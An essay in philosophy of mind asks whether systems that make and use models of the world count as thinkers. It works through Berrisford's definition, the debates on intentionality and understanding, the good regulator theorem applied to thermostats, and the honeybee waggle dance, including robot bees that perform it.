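# Whether a machine that makes and uses models of the world counts as a thinker

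## A definition of a thinker and the terms it rests on

Whether a machine can think is a question in the philosophy of mind, and since Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) it has also been a question in computer science. People who disagree about the answer often mean different things by "think". If one person takes thinking to include feeling and another takes it to mean solving problems, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine while agreeing on all the facts about it. A definition that mentions neither brains nor feelings makes the question easier to handle, because one can check which machines meet it and then ask separately whether those machines understand anything.

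Graham Berrisford has written a definition of this kind. He is director and principal tutor of Avancier Limited, and his subject is enterprise architecture, the practice of describing a business and its computer systems as a whole and planning how to change them. He publishes his own work, and says on *From Systems to Society*, the index of his website, that he withdrew his books from Amazon because he thinks his LinkedIn articles are better. His definition of a thinker reads like a generalisation of the enterprise architect's job, which Berrisford (2016), in *System theory terminology*, describes as observing the systems a business has, envisaging the ones it is to have, and describing both. The definition has no academic authority, but he explains its terms and does not exclude machines.

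### Thinkers, models and phenomena

In *A thinking triad*, an article he was still revising in 2024, Berrisford defines a thinker as "an entity able to observe and envisage, create and use models of, phenomena". A thinker may also share its models. A phenomenon is "one or more things as they are perceived or envisaged to be". A model is "something created or used to represent or symbolize selected features of something else", which can be a theory, a type or a plain description. To observe is to detect phenomena, such as horses, with sensors and to make models, memories or descriptions from what the sensors pick up. To envisage is to make a model of something the sensors have not picked up, such as a unicorn, typically by reworking models already in memory.

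Berrisford draws the definition as a triangle, with thinkers and phenomena at the lower corners and models at the top. Thinkers create and use models, models represent phenomena, and along the base, thinkers observe and envisage phenomena. Berrisford (2017) points out in *Triangular philosophies* that each relation is many-to-many. One thinker can make several models of the same thing, even conflicting ones, such as the wave and particle models of light, and several people can contribute to one model that none of them can hold entirely in mind.

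He offers the triangle as a correction to older ones. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards published a well-known one in 1923, with a thought, a word and a thing at its corners, and the American philosopher Charles Peirce had a similar scheme. Berrisford objects that these schemes put thoughts and words in separate corners, although both are physical structures that stand for something else. He puts all such structures in the top corner, including memories in a brain, spoken sentences, drawings and computer files. Because he groups files with memories, whether something is a thinker does not depend on what its models are made of.

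Before he wrote of thinkers, he wrote of describers, and he explicitly included machines among them. *Description Theory* (2016) defines a describer as "a thing (organism or machine) that can create and use a description". He granted there that AI machines create and use descriptions with neural networks, but he put the human ability to describe and build complex systems on another level altogether. He last updated the article in February 2019, years before chatbots built on large language models came into general use.

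This openness seems slightly at odds with his view, which follows the biologist Humberto Maturana, that knowledge is a biological phenomenon and that nothing described anything before life began. The two positions are compatible if organisms came first and built the machines, and Berrisford (2017) does write in *Implications for philosophy* that people "(and now their computing devices)" abstract concepts from what exists and happens.

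The idea that thinking uses models is older than Berrisford's triangle. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives, choose the best and prepare for situations before they arise. He described three steps: a process in the world becomes symbols, inference leads from these to other symbols, and those turn back into an act or into an expectation that events can confirm. He took a model to be any physical system whose parts have similar relations to those of the thing it imitates, and one of his examples was a machine, Kelvin's tide predictor. Berrisford's encoding and decoding correspond to the first and third steps. The second, which models events before they happen, comes closest to what Berrisford means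 by envisaging, and it is the easiest to overlook when someone applies the definition loosely.

### Where a model gets its meaning

Berrisford describes creating a model as encoding, or putting information about a phenomenon into some structure, and using a model as decoding, or getting the information out again. He holds that the structure has no meaning between encoding and decoding. In *The evolution of intelligence and civilization* (2018), he applies this to brains as well as to paper. On this view, a memory has no meaning on its own. Meaning arises only when an animal encodes a perception into memory and when it decodes the memory into an action or a conscious thought. With messages, a sender encodes and a receiver decodes, each relying on a language.

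In *How we share knowledge*, Berrisford (2016) gives the example of a distress call that the sender encodes as SOS and a receiver with a different code decodes as an order for sausages. The same three letters have different meanings for the two because they use different codes. In a harder example, from Berrisford's replies to a reader's questions, someone writes down the formula for an ellipse, and then humanity dies out before any alien has evolved to read it. Berrisford answers that the formula can represent an ellipse only to an actor able to decode it.

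One can dispute this. A tree's rings vary with its age whether or not a forester counts them, and Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), built a theory of mind on a sense of "information" that doesn't require a reader. Berrisford has a reply of sorts in his discussion of particles that happen to form an ellipse. He writes that the shape is an ellipse but describes one only to an actor who interprets it that way. On that view, tree rings are evidence and become a model when somebody takes them as a record of years.

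Berrisford derives his account of understanding from the same premise. To understand a memory or a message, he writes, "is to know when and how to use it to do something". Because he is also defining knowing, this is circular unless "know" here means having a skill, as in knowing how to swim. On that reading the test is practical, and a bird that hears an alarm call and flies off has understood the call. It also follows that a system could hold an excellent model and understand none of it, if it never knew when to use it. Even on Berrisford's terms, then, meeting the definition of a thinker is different from understanding something.

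### Four abilities, joined by "and" or by "or"

The definition names four abilities: observing, envisaging, creating models and using them. Berrisford joins them with "and", but his wording is looser elsewhere. In his definition of a model, he writes "created or used". One of his triangles for honeybees includes observing pollen sources but omits envisaging, while another includes both.

The definition can be read in three ways. The strict reading requires a thinker to have all four abilities. The middle reading requires it to both create and use models, but also to have only one of observing and envisaging at minimum. The loose reading requires at least one of observing and envisaging, and at least one of encoding and decoding. Of the sixteen possible combinations of abilities, the strict reading admits one, the middle reading three and the loose reading nine.

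A plain digital camera with a fixed lens and no screen has a sensor that detects light and a processor that encodes the result as a file of numbers representing the scene. It matters that the camera is digital, because Berrisford's *A thinking triad* limits models to symbolic ones and excludes iconic ones such as statues. A paper print resembles the scene, whereas an image file is useless to anyone without the code. The camera never models a scene it has not detected, and it only stores the file. Because it observes and encodes but does nothing more, it is a thinker only on the loose reading.

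A music player does the reverse, decoding a stored recording into sound, but it has no microphone and makes no models. It doesn't count as a thinker even on the loose reading, because it doesn't observe or envisage any phenomenon. It would qualify only if any single ability of the four were enough.

A dog smells a rabbit, remembers the hedge where the rabbit vanished, and goes back there the next morning. This involves observing, encoding and decoding. It is harder to tell from outside whether the dog also envisages, since it may expect a rabbit or may only have formed a habit. Berrisford, drawing on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, argues that perception mixes observing with envisaging, because a brain makes a best guess at what it is sensing. If that is right, a dog envisages whenever it looks at something, and it counts as a thinker on the strict reading.

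The middle reading also admits a dictaphone, which hardly anybody would call a thinker. A dictaphone picks up sound, encodes it and turns the recording back into sound. Playback counts as use because, for Berrisford, an actor uses a model when it decodes the model and does anything at all with it. But the recording makes no difference to what the dictaphone does next, and only the listener acts on it. If using a model means that the model guides the system's own behaviour, the dog still qualifies but the dictaphone does not.

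| | Observes | Envisages | Encodes | Decodes | Readings it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digital camera | yes | no | yes | no | loose |
| Music player | no | no | no | yes | none |
| Dictaphone | yes | no | yes | yes, as playback | middle and loose |
| Dog | yes | probably | yes | yes | all, if it envisages |

The repair leaves some cases unresolved. Some cameras track a moving subject, estimate where it will be when the shutter opens, and focus the lens accordingly. Such a camera has all four abilities, though only for a very narrow subject matter: it detects, encodes, extrapolates to a position it has not yet detected, and acts on the result. The strict reading therefore excludes a cheap camera but admits a better one. Either autofocus is a very modest form of thinking or the definition needs an addition. A thermostat raises the same choice, but its case is complicated by the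 good regulator theorem, a result in cybernetics about whether a controller must model what it controls.

### Intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a dog's memory of a rabbit is about a rabbit. The word has no special connection with intending to act. Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) and argued that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. Judging and loving always have an object, and in his view no physical phenomenon has one in this way. The object need not exist, since a person can fear a burglar who is not there.

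The printed word "Paris", however, is a physical thing that is about Paris. Later philosophers, including John Haugeland and John Searle, handled such cases by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A word, a road sign or an image file has derived intentionality, which means it is about something because people made it to be about that thing or interpret it that way. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without needing an interpreter. Some states seem to require original intentionality, because otherwise every interpreter's states would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

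Berrisford's account of meaning faces this regress. He denies that memories have meaning on their own, so he cannot stop the regress at the brain. In practice, he stops it at action. When a bee watches another bee's dance and then finds the pollen, Berrisford takes this to suggest that the two bees have shared knowledge. If success in action is enough for a bee, a machine that acts on its own models has at least a claim to the same treatment.

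In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality. He imagined a vending machine built to accept American quarters and later moved to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same mechanism. The machine's internal state is the same in both countries. Whether accepting the Panamanian coin is an error depends on the job the owners have given the machine. Dennett thought that people are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners. Searle disagreed, and with his Chinese Room argument he tried to show that running a program is never enough for understanding.

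The vending machine example shows that the dispute is partly about error. A state that is about something can misrepresent it, and somebody or something has to determine what counts as getting it wrong. Berrisford defines a model's truth as how accurate it proves when tested, but he also holds, in *Implications for philosophy*, that "true" means true enough and that observers may disagree about what is enough. The standard can therefore depend on the observer. An animal with a bad model may go hungry or worse, so it has its own reason to care about accuracy. A machine's margin of error is usually set by its owner, which makes it harder to call a mistake the machine's own.

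Intentionality requires less than understanding. A child who has heard that black holes exist has a belief about them but may understand almost nothing about them. Most philosophers also distinguish intentionality from consciousness, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Brentano would have disagreed, because he thought every mental act was conscious. Berrisford follows the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in declining to discuss consciousness directly, so his definition leaves open whether a thinker must be conscious.

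### Four ingredients of understanding

If aboutness is not enough for understanding, something has to be added. *Machine understanding* (2026), by Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm, Olga Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo, sorts the candidates into two core accounts and two further requirements that can be attached to either, without defending any one account. The four work in cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology. They treat every claim about machine understanding as having the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target, such as English syntax or falling objects.

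On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal properties, such as representations or algorithms, so a test score is only indirect evidence of it. The standard worry is that a system might have the right structure without using it. A person's brain could encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it, and few would say that person understands gravity.

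On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, such as making predictions, solving problems and saying what would have happened if things had been different. Chen and colleagues trace this account to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, to behaviourism and to the Turing test. It is hard to infer a general ability from a finite set of observed successes, because AI systems can overfit to familiar tests and make mistakes when the data shift slightly. Chen and colleagues use a running example of a lookup table and a formula that both predict how far an object falls to show that the two core accounts can lead to different conclusions.

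The first further requirement is causal history. A network trained on labelled photographs puts a picture in "class 949". Nothing in the number or the network's internal features identifies strawberries, but the training photographs in that class showed strawberries, and the human labellers had strawberries in mind. The same requirement would explain why an AI therapist that has had years of sessions with a patient named Alex understands that Alex and not a stranger with the same name, even though sessions with the stranger would have left the system in exactly the same state. Some philosophers think that language models inherit a connection to strawberries from the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that a real connection requires senses or an intention to communicate.

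Experience is the other requirement, and the hardest to test. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. But people often feel that they understand something when they do not, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker role for experience. Perhaps only someone who has loved can build an adequate internal model of love. The understanding would then lie in the model, and experience would be the way to acquire it.

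Berrisford's definition combines parts of several accounts on this list. Creating models satisfies the model-based account to some degree, using them partly satisfies the ability account, and observing adds some causal history, because the model then comes from what the sensors detected. The definition leaves out experience. It also doesn't allow for degrees of understanding. On one view that Chen and colleagues describe, a model with Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary orbits, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. Berrisford recognizes such differences when he discusses animals and businesses, where he thinks it is more useful to ask how complete and accurate a model is than whether there is one. Under his definition, however, even a minimal model is enough to make something a thinker.

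### Six questions for every case

The nine cases below range from a thermostat to a large language model of 2026. The same six questions apply to each case, starting with conditions that many ordinary devices meet. This order does not come from Berrisford or from Chen and colleagues.

1. **Does the system observe or envisage?** The "or" is deliberate. A system that has only ever received text has no eyes or ears, and it would be hasty to dismiss it on that ground before looking at anything else.

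2. **Does it hold a model?** There has to be a structure that stands for selected features of something else. A chain of causes leading from input to output may contain no such structure, however well it works.

3. **Does it use the model itself?** The dictaphone fails here. The model must make a difference to what the system goes on to do, whatever use its owners also make of it.

4. **Can the model be wrong by a standard that no onlooker sets?** This is the test for original intentionality. One candidate for the standard is history: on some theories natural selection or learning gives a state the function of representing something, and the state is in error when it fails at that.

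5. **Does its use carry over to new situations?** A system that has stored its answers will do well until someone asks for one it has not stored. How new a situation has to be is open to argument, and the answer changes the verdict in several of the cases.

6. **Does understanding need experience as well?** The other five questions concern facts about a system that somebody could in principle find out. This one concerns the concept of understanding, and a person who answers yes can accept every finding about a machine's models and abilities and still deny that it understands anything.

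## The thermostat: whether controlling something requires a model of it

A room thermostat is about the simplest machine that anyone has seriously credited with beliefs. It is also a regulator, and the good regulator theorem appears to imply that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates. If the theorem does imply this, a thermostat comes close to meeting Berrisford's definition of a thinker and raises the same doubt about that definition as the autofocus camera does.

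### What the metal strip does

A mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals, often brass and steel, joined face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends one way when the room heats up and the other way when it cools. When the room cools enough, the end of the strip closes an electrical circuit and the boiler starts. Turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend to close the circuit, so the dial's position stores the temperature the householder wants. The heating goes off at a slightly higher temperature than it comes on, so the switch also stores some information about the recent past. Between the two temperatures, it is on if the room was last cold and off if the room was last warm.

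A thermostat needs very little information. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), points out that it has no information about how much heat the boiler delivers. Doubling the boiler's power would not change the thermostat's performance, except that the house could stay warm in colder weather.

One could describe the bend as just a link in a causal chain. Tim van Gelder argued along these lines in 1995 about a similar device, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder thought that equations of motion describe this better than saying that one stands for the other. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the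 angle does stand for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. But that test is easy to pass, since by the same reasoning the wire of a doorbell stands for the visitor's finger.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. Engineers had treated modelling as one option among several. Conant and Ashby also hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its owner's chances of survival.

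In Conant and Ashby's proof, the system is in some state S, such as the weather acting on a house, and the regulator makes a response R. Together they produce an outcome Z, such as the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby assume that each state has a fixed probability, that a regulator is defined by the probability of each response in each state, and that the state and response together determine the outcome. To keep the proof short, they also assume that all the best regulators produce the same probability distribution of outcomes.

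A regulator is optimal, in their sense, if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. Only steadiness counts by this standard, so a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit scores almost perfectly, an example Harwood repeats from Daniel Scholten.

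The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. To see why, suppose that cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and that a house has a heater, which adds 4°C, and a cooler, which removes up to 4°C but cuts out at 20°C. The table gives the indoor temperature.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 16 | 16 |
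| Mild | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Hot | 28 | 24 | 20 |

If the regulator never does anything, the house is at 16, 20 and 24 degrees a third of the time each, and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. A better regulator heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather, and on mild days either heats or does nothing, with equal probability. The house is then at 20 degrees five times in six and at 24 degrees once in six, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always does nothing on mild days, the house is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

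The general proof works in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes reaches one outcome and sometimes another from the same state. Let p be the overall probability of the more common outcome and q that of the rarer one. Moving a little probability from the rarer to the more common outcome changes the entropy at a rate of log₂(q/p), which is negative when q is smaller than p. (If p and q are equal, any shift makes them unequal and lowers the entropy.) An optimal regulator's entropy can't be lowered any further, so it must reach a single outcome from each state. It may still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, as it could between doing nothing and cooling on a mild day. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. If the regulator always gives the same response to a given state, its behaviour is a function from states to responses.

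### How little the word "model" means here

The table has two simplest optimal regulators. One does nothing on mild days, and the other cools on both mild and hot days. Nobody could tell a mild day from a hot one by watching the second regulator, but by the theorem it is as good a model of the weather as the first. If every entry in one column of the table were 20, the regulator could give that response in any weather. The response would still be a function of the state, but as Harwood writes, it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model of anything.

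Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof gives the regulator the system's state as input, so a device that simply passed its input through would count as a model. He shows how to repair this by giving the regulator only data from which the state can be worked out. Even then, the proof shows only that the best regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then chooses a response. It may get from data to response in some other way.

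The paper's title refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only those without unnecessary complexity. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this in their comments on the proof, and the mathematician John Baez noted it in a 2016 blog post, as Wentworth did later. Conant and Ashby also concede that they found no natural boundary between models and other things. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map to relations that only a mathematician could describe.

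It is doubtful whether the theorem covers a room thermostat. In Harwood's version, the thermostat measures the weather. Kennaway objects that it measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and so acts only after something has gone wrong. Harwood suggests splitting time into steps, so that the outcome at one step is part of the state at the next, but Kennaway answers that a thermostat has no time steps. Conant and Ashby distinguish between responding to an error and acting before it occurs. A cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but if icy air blows past the animal, nerves in the skin prompt the body to act before the blood has cooled. They call the method that waits for an error primitive and inferior, because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, but they claim that their theorem extends to it in a weaker form.

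Control theorists have a separate result for regulators that work by feedback, the internal model principle. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer, gives the usual short statement of it, that such a regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. The principle applies to controllers that remove an error completely, which an on-off thermostat never does. A more precise controller keeps a running sum of past errors and uses it to set the heating. In a house that leaks heat at a constant rate, the sum grows until the heating exactly matches the loss, and then stays constant. Kennaway sees no model in controllers of this kind, but the sum does track the size of the leak, which no sensor measures and a bent strip does not track.

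Wentworth also gives four conditions that would together force a regulator to build a model in the ordinary sense. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must receive some information early and store it until it acts. It must store no more information than it needs. Finally, its task must depend on later information, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the states of the system. A thermostat has one task and acts at once on what it senses, so it doesn't need to store such probabilities.

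Berrisford draws more from the theorem than it proves. He changes "be a model" to "have a model", or have access to one, and puts regulators in the corner of his triangle where thinkers usually go. In *Systems in general* (2016), he claims that biology and sociology had proved the theorem long before anyone stated it, because animals and businesses remember the things they monitor and update those memories as messages come in. This is a reasonable observation about animals and businesses, but it doesn't follow from a proof about functions, and it isn't true of a thermostat.

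### What an onlooker can read into a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general theorem with a different idea of a model. Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with what it senses. It need not sense the whole state of its environment. An observer picks a "good set" of situations, for example those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once they are in it.

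The observer can derive the agent's beliefs from that collection. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the collection, and treats the list as what the agent believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a reasoner's would. After each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every state that the old list and the reading leave possible. It may include more, since a reasoner may forget. They also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when such beliefs fit it and always place the environment within the good set.

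For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 22, in a room that never warms or cools by more than one degree between readings. The room is then between 19 and 22 degrees while the heating is on, and between 20 and 23 while it is off. On this account, these are the only two beliefs the thermostat can have. Each reading would allow a much more exact belief, but the switch retains only whether the heating is on.

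A doorstop also has a belief by this method. It succeeds in holding a door open just by being there, and it has only one internal state, so its single belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They put a detective at the opposite extreme, whose state of mind changes in detail with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a given model is, but a thermostat with two beliefs is plainly much closer to the doorstop than to the detective. They also acknowledge that the observer decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how to interpret its states. Another observer could choose differently, but the regularities that make an interpretation possible belong to the system.

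### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett on the thermostat's beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended ascribing beliefs to machines in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine. A thermostat, he wrote, can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and has no other beliefs. McCarthy granted that people can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them. He included them for the sake of the theory, much as mathematicians include zero and one among the numbers even though nobody needs arithmetic to count one object.

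John Searle replied in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He also thought such a theory would have nothing left to explain, since the study of the mind is meant to find out what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that no one can say what it would mean for a piece of metal to have a nervous belief.

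The appeal to a starting fact is weaker than it sounds, because scientists sometimes revise their clearest cases, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. But zoologists gained something from that change. McCarthy needs a similar gain, and by his own account the thermostat itself provides none.

Daniel Dennett's work offers a way to judge when it is useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one ascribes to it the beliefs and desires that it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. In "True Believers" (1981), he noted that one could say that even a lectern believes it is at the centre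 of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but one could predict that without ascribing any beliefs or desires to it.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) made the test more exact. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list of it, even if no one has found that description. Dennett used the example of the Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules turn cells on and off. One could build a chess-playing computer in it from a vast number of cells. An onlooker could predict the computer's moves by applying the rules to every cell, or by asking what a good player would do. The second method is far quicker, and it is worth using even if it is sometimes wrong.

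By this test, belief adds hardly anything to the description of a thermostat. "On at 20, off at 22" is enough to predict what it will do, whether it uses a metal strip or an electronic sensor. Dennett still counted thermostats as believers, at the bottom of the scale, and explained what they lack. The same mechanism, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it ties its state to rooms or heat. Each addition, such as eyes to see shivering occupants or a way to check the fuel, would leave fewer other situations that suit it. Dennett saw no single step at which such a machine would begin to represent its world. Virgo and colleagues cite his work as an ancestor of theirs, and their detective differs from their doorstop in much the same way.

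### Using a model when its object is absent

Philosophers who want a stricter criterion usually require that a representation still function when what it represents is absent. John Haugeland took this view in 1991, and Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that the problems that really require representation involve things that are absent, unreal or merely possible. The requirement fits Craik's account of a model as something an organism can use to try out an action before taking it.

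The metal strip in a simple thermostat fails the test. If someone carries the thermostat down to the cellar, the strip will keep the bend it had in the living room for a minute or two, but the device makes no use of this delay and would work better without it. Some modern thermostats may pass. They record how fast a house warms up and start the boiler early enough to reach 20 degrees by seven in the morning, so they act on a temperature that no sensor has yet detected. A robot that works out its position from the turning of its wheels, an example from the discussion of Harwood's article, also passes. When its wheels slip, its estimate drifts from its true position, and it steers by the estimate.

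One objection is that the requirement is too strict, because a person reaching for a cup in plain view presumably represents the cup even though it is there the whole time. The reply is that the structure only has to be capable of guiding behaviour without its object, even if it isn't doing so now. A person who shuts their eyes midway through the reach can still find the cup.

The requirement that a model be used in its object's absence is also too lax to stand alone. A timer that turns on the heating at six every morning works without sensing anything, and a dishwasher runs through its programme whether or not there are dishes in it. Neither has a structure that its own interactions with the world have formed or corrected. The requirement is therefore best treated as a minimum. It excludes the strip, but the timer has to be excluded on other grounds.

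### The six questions

1. The thermostat observes, if detecting the temperature of its own strip is enough. It does not envisage anything. A thermostat that predicts how long the house will take to warm up does both.

2. The ordinary kind holds no model that could work without the room. The predictive kind holds a small one, consisting of little more than a rate of warming.

3. The bend of the strip does control what the device goes on to do, so a thermostat is ahead of the dictaphone here. What it lacks is a model to use.

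4. No error belongs to the thermostat itself. If someone hangs it above a lamp, the boiler stays off while the family freezes, but the strip has responded correctly to the air around it. The mistake is relative to what the family wanted. The predictive kind can get the warming time wrong, but it matters only because somebody set the alarm for seven.

5. It copes with new weather and new houses without adjustment. It does not cope with a new task: if someone wires the same contact to a cooler, it will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it running.

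6. Whether understanding also needs experience makes no difference to the ordinary thermostat, which has already failed for want of a model. For the predictive kind, someone who demands experience has one more reason to say no, but its single stored rate gives it little to understand with in any case.

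## The honeybee's dance and the robot that copies it: how a signal gets its meaning

A thermostat hung above a lamp can leave a room cold, but this is a mistake only by the standard of the people in the room. When a honeybee's dance directs her nestmates to an empty meadow, the colony loses food whether or not anyone is watching. The dance is therefore a better candidate for a signal with a meaning of its own. Engineers have also built robots that perform the dance in live hives, so one can compare a bee that has visited the flowers with a robot that sends the same signal without having been there.

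### Reading a dance

A forager that has found good food more than about 100 metres away dances on the vertical comb when she returns to the dark hive. She runs forward in a straight line, wagging her abdomen, then circles back to where she began and runs again. She usually alternates between circling left and right, so her path forms a figure of eight. Other bees follow close behind and touch her with their antennae.

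In his Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee*, the zoologist Karl von Frisch (1973) explained how the honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food. Straight up on the comb stands for the direction of the sun. If the food lies 40° to the left of the sun, the bee makes her wagging run 40° to the left of vertical. The length of the run gives the distance, from about half a second of wagging for 200 metres to about four seconds for 4,500 metres.

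Suppose that the sun is due south, at a compass bearing of 180°, and a bee makes one-second runs 40° to the left of vertical. The bearing of the food is

180° − 40° = 140°, or roughly south-east.

A straight line between von Frisch's two figures adds 4,300 metres over 3.5 seconds, which is about 1,230 metres for each extra second of wagging. The range is then

200 + (1.0 − 0.5) × 1,230 ≈ 800 metres.

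Later in the day, when the sun has moved to 220°, a dance for the same food has to point 80° to the left. The range is only a rough estimate, because the slope of the line varies from one environment to another, according to the review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*. The angle varies too. Science News' *Honeybees waggle to communicate* reports that even in ordinary hives, the extremes in a set of six runs can differ by slightly more than 30°.

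To dance, a bee has to store the course of her flight until she is back in the dark hive. She also keeps track of the sun as it moves. In 1949, von Frisch closed up a hive whose bees had been feeding 200 metres to the west and moved it five kilometres to flat meadows they had never seen. He put out bowls with the familiar scent 200 metres from the hive in four directions. The sun had been low in the west on the bees' last trips and was now in the south-east, so flying at the old angle to it would have taken them the wrong way. Of 29 marked bees, 27 reached a bowl within three hours, and 20 of those went west. The bees were using a stored record of the sun's daily course, which a bent metal strip does not have.

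### Whether the followers read it

The fact that a human observer can read a dance doesn't show that bees do. The American biologist Adrian Wenner and his colleagues accepted that the dance contains information about the food's location but thought that recruits find the food by smell alone. Von Frisch himself found that smell matters. When dancers came from a bowl scented with peppermint, recruits also visited other peppermint bowls in the meadow and ignored different scents.

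He answered Wenner by turning a hive on its side. With the comb flat and the sky hidden, dancers had neither gravity nor the sun to go by, and they danced in all directions. Recruits then visited scented plates on every side of the hive. When he set the hive upright again, the dances became orderly, and within minutes new recruits were heading for the feeding place, 230 metres away. Soon none came to the plates in the other three directions, although the scents outside had not changed.

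In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) put a small transponder on each recruit's back and tracked its flight by radar. The recruits flew straight to the area around a feeder 200 metres away and then began to search. Recruits that the team released from a different starting point flew the course that would have been right from the hive and arrived where there was no feeder, so the smell of food could not have led them there.

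There is some evidence that recruits learn a place from the dance as well as a course. A group that included Werner, Gallistel and Menzel (2023) also caught recruits at the hive exit and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew roughly in the direction the dance indicated, but their later searching shifted towards the food's true position. The group concluded that recruits can relate the dance to what they know of the surrounding landscape. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) forced bees through tunnels that led them off course. On leaving the tunnel, the bees turned towards the food at once. Their average bearing was right, but individual bearings were widely scattered, so any place a recruit has in mind is only approximate.

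The code is partly inherited. Different species of honeybee wag for different lengths of time to signal the same distance, and they keep their own timing when raised in another species' hive. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees*, asked what learning adds. Each of their five experimental colonies began with a queen and 2,800 one-day-old bees, none of which had ever danced. The five control colonies were the same size but combined 200 one-day-old bees with 2,600 bees of all ages, according to the team's protocol, *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (2023). The team trained foragers to visit a feeder 150 metres away, filmed the first dances of five bees in each colony, and filmed the same bees again twenty days later.

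The bees that grew up without experienced dancers varied more in direction from run to run than the control bees did. Their runs also lasted longer, which signalled a feeder farther away than the real one. After twenty days their directions were more consistent, but their runs were still too long.

The missing teachers may not explain all of this. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, found that dancers become less precise when they have few followers. The experimental colonies had fewer followers per dance than the controls, so a small audience may have caused some of the early errors. Audience size can't explain the later improvement, because the audiences in those colonies did not grow significantly.

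### Two machines in the hive

In *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992) describe a model bee made of brass and beeswax, with a piece of razor blade for wings. It spent twelve hours in the hive before the tests to take on the colony's smell, because the bees were likely to attack it otherwise. During the tests, it danced, buzzed and released drops of scented sugar water, while a computer adjusted its angle every three minutes to account for the sun's movement.

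In two experiments on direction, observers waited by eight scented baits, each 370 metres from the hive and 45° from the next. They counted 22 bees in one experiment and 33 in the other, and about 80% of these came to the bait in the direction the machine's dance indicated. The bees were unmarked, so the observers may have counted some twice. The machine was less successful at signalling distance. When it signalled 1,500 metres, 20% and 36% of the bees in two experiments appeared at baits 1,000 metres away or more, compared with 4% and 7% when it signalled 250 metres. Most bees searched near the hive in both cases.

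The machine could also perform dances that no bee would. In one, the wagging run pointed in the opposite direction to the figure of eight as a whole. About half the bees went where the wagging run pointed, and fewer than a tenth went the other way. The bees were evidently taking their direction from the wagging run.

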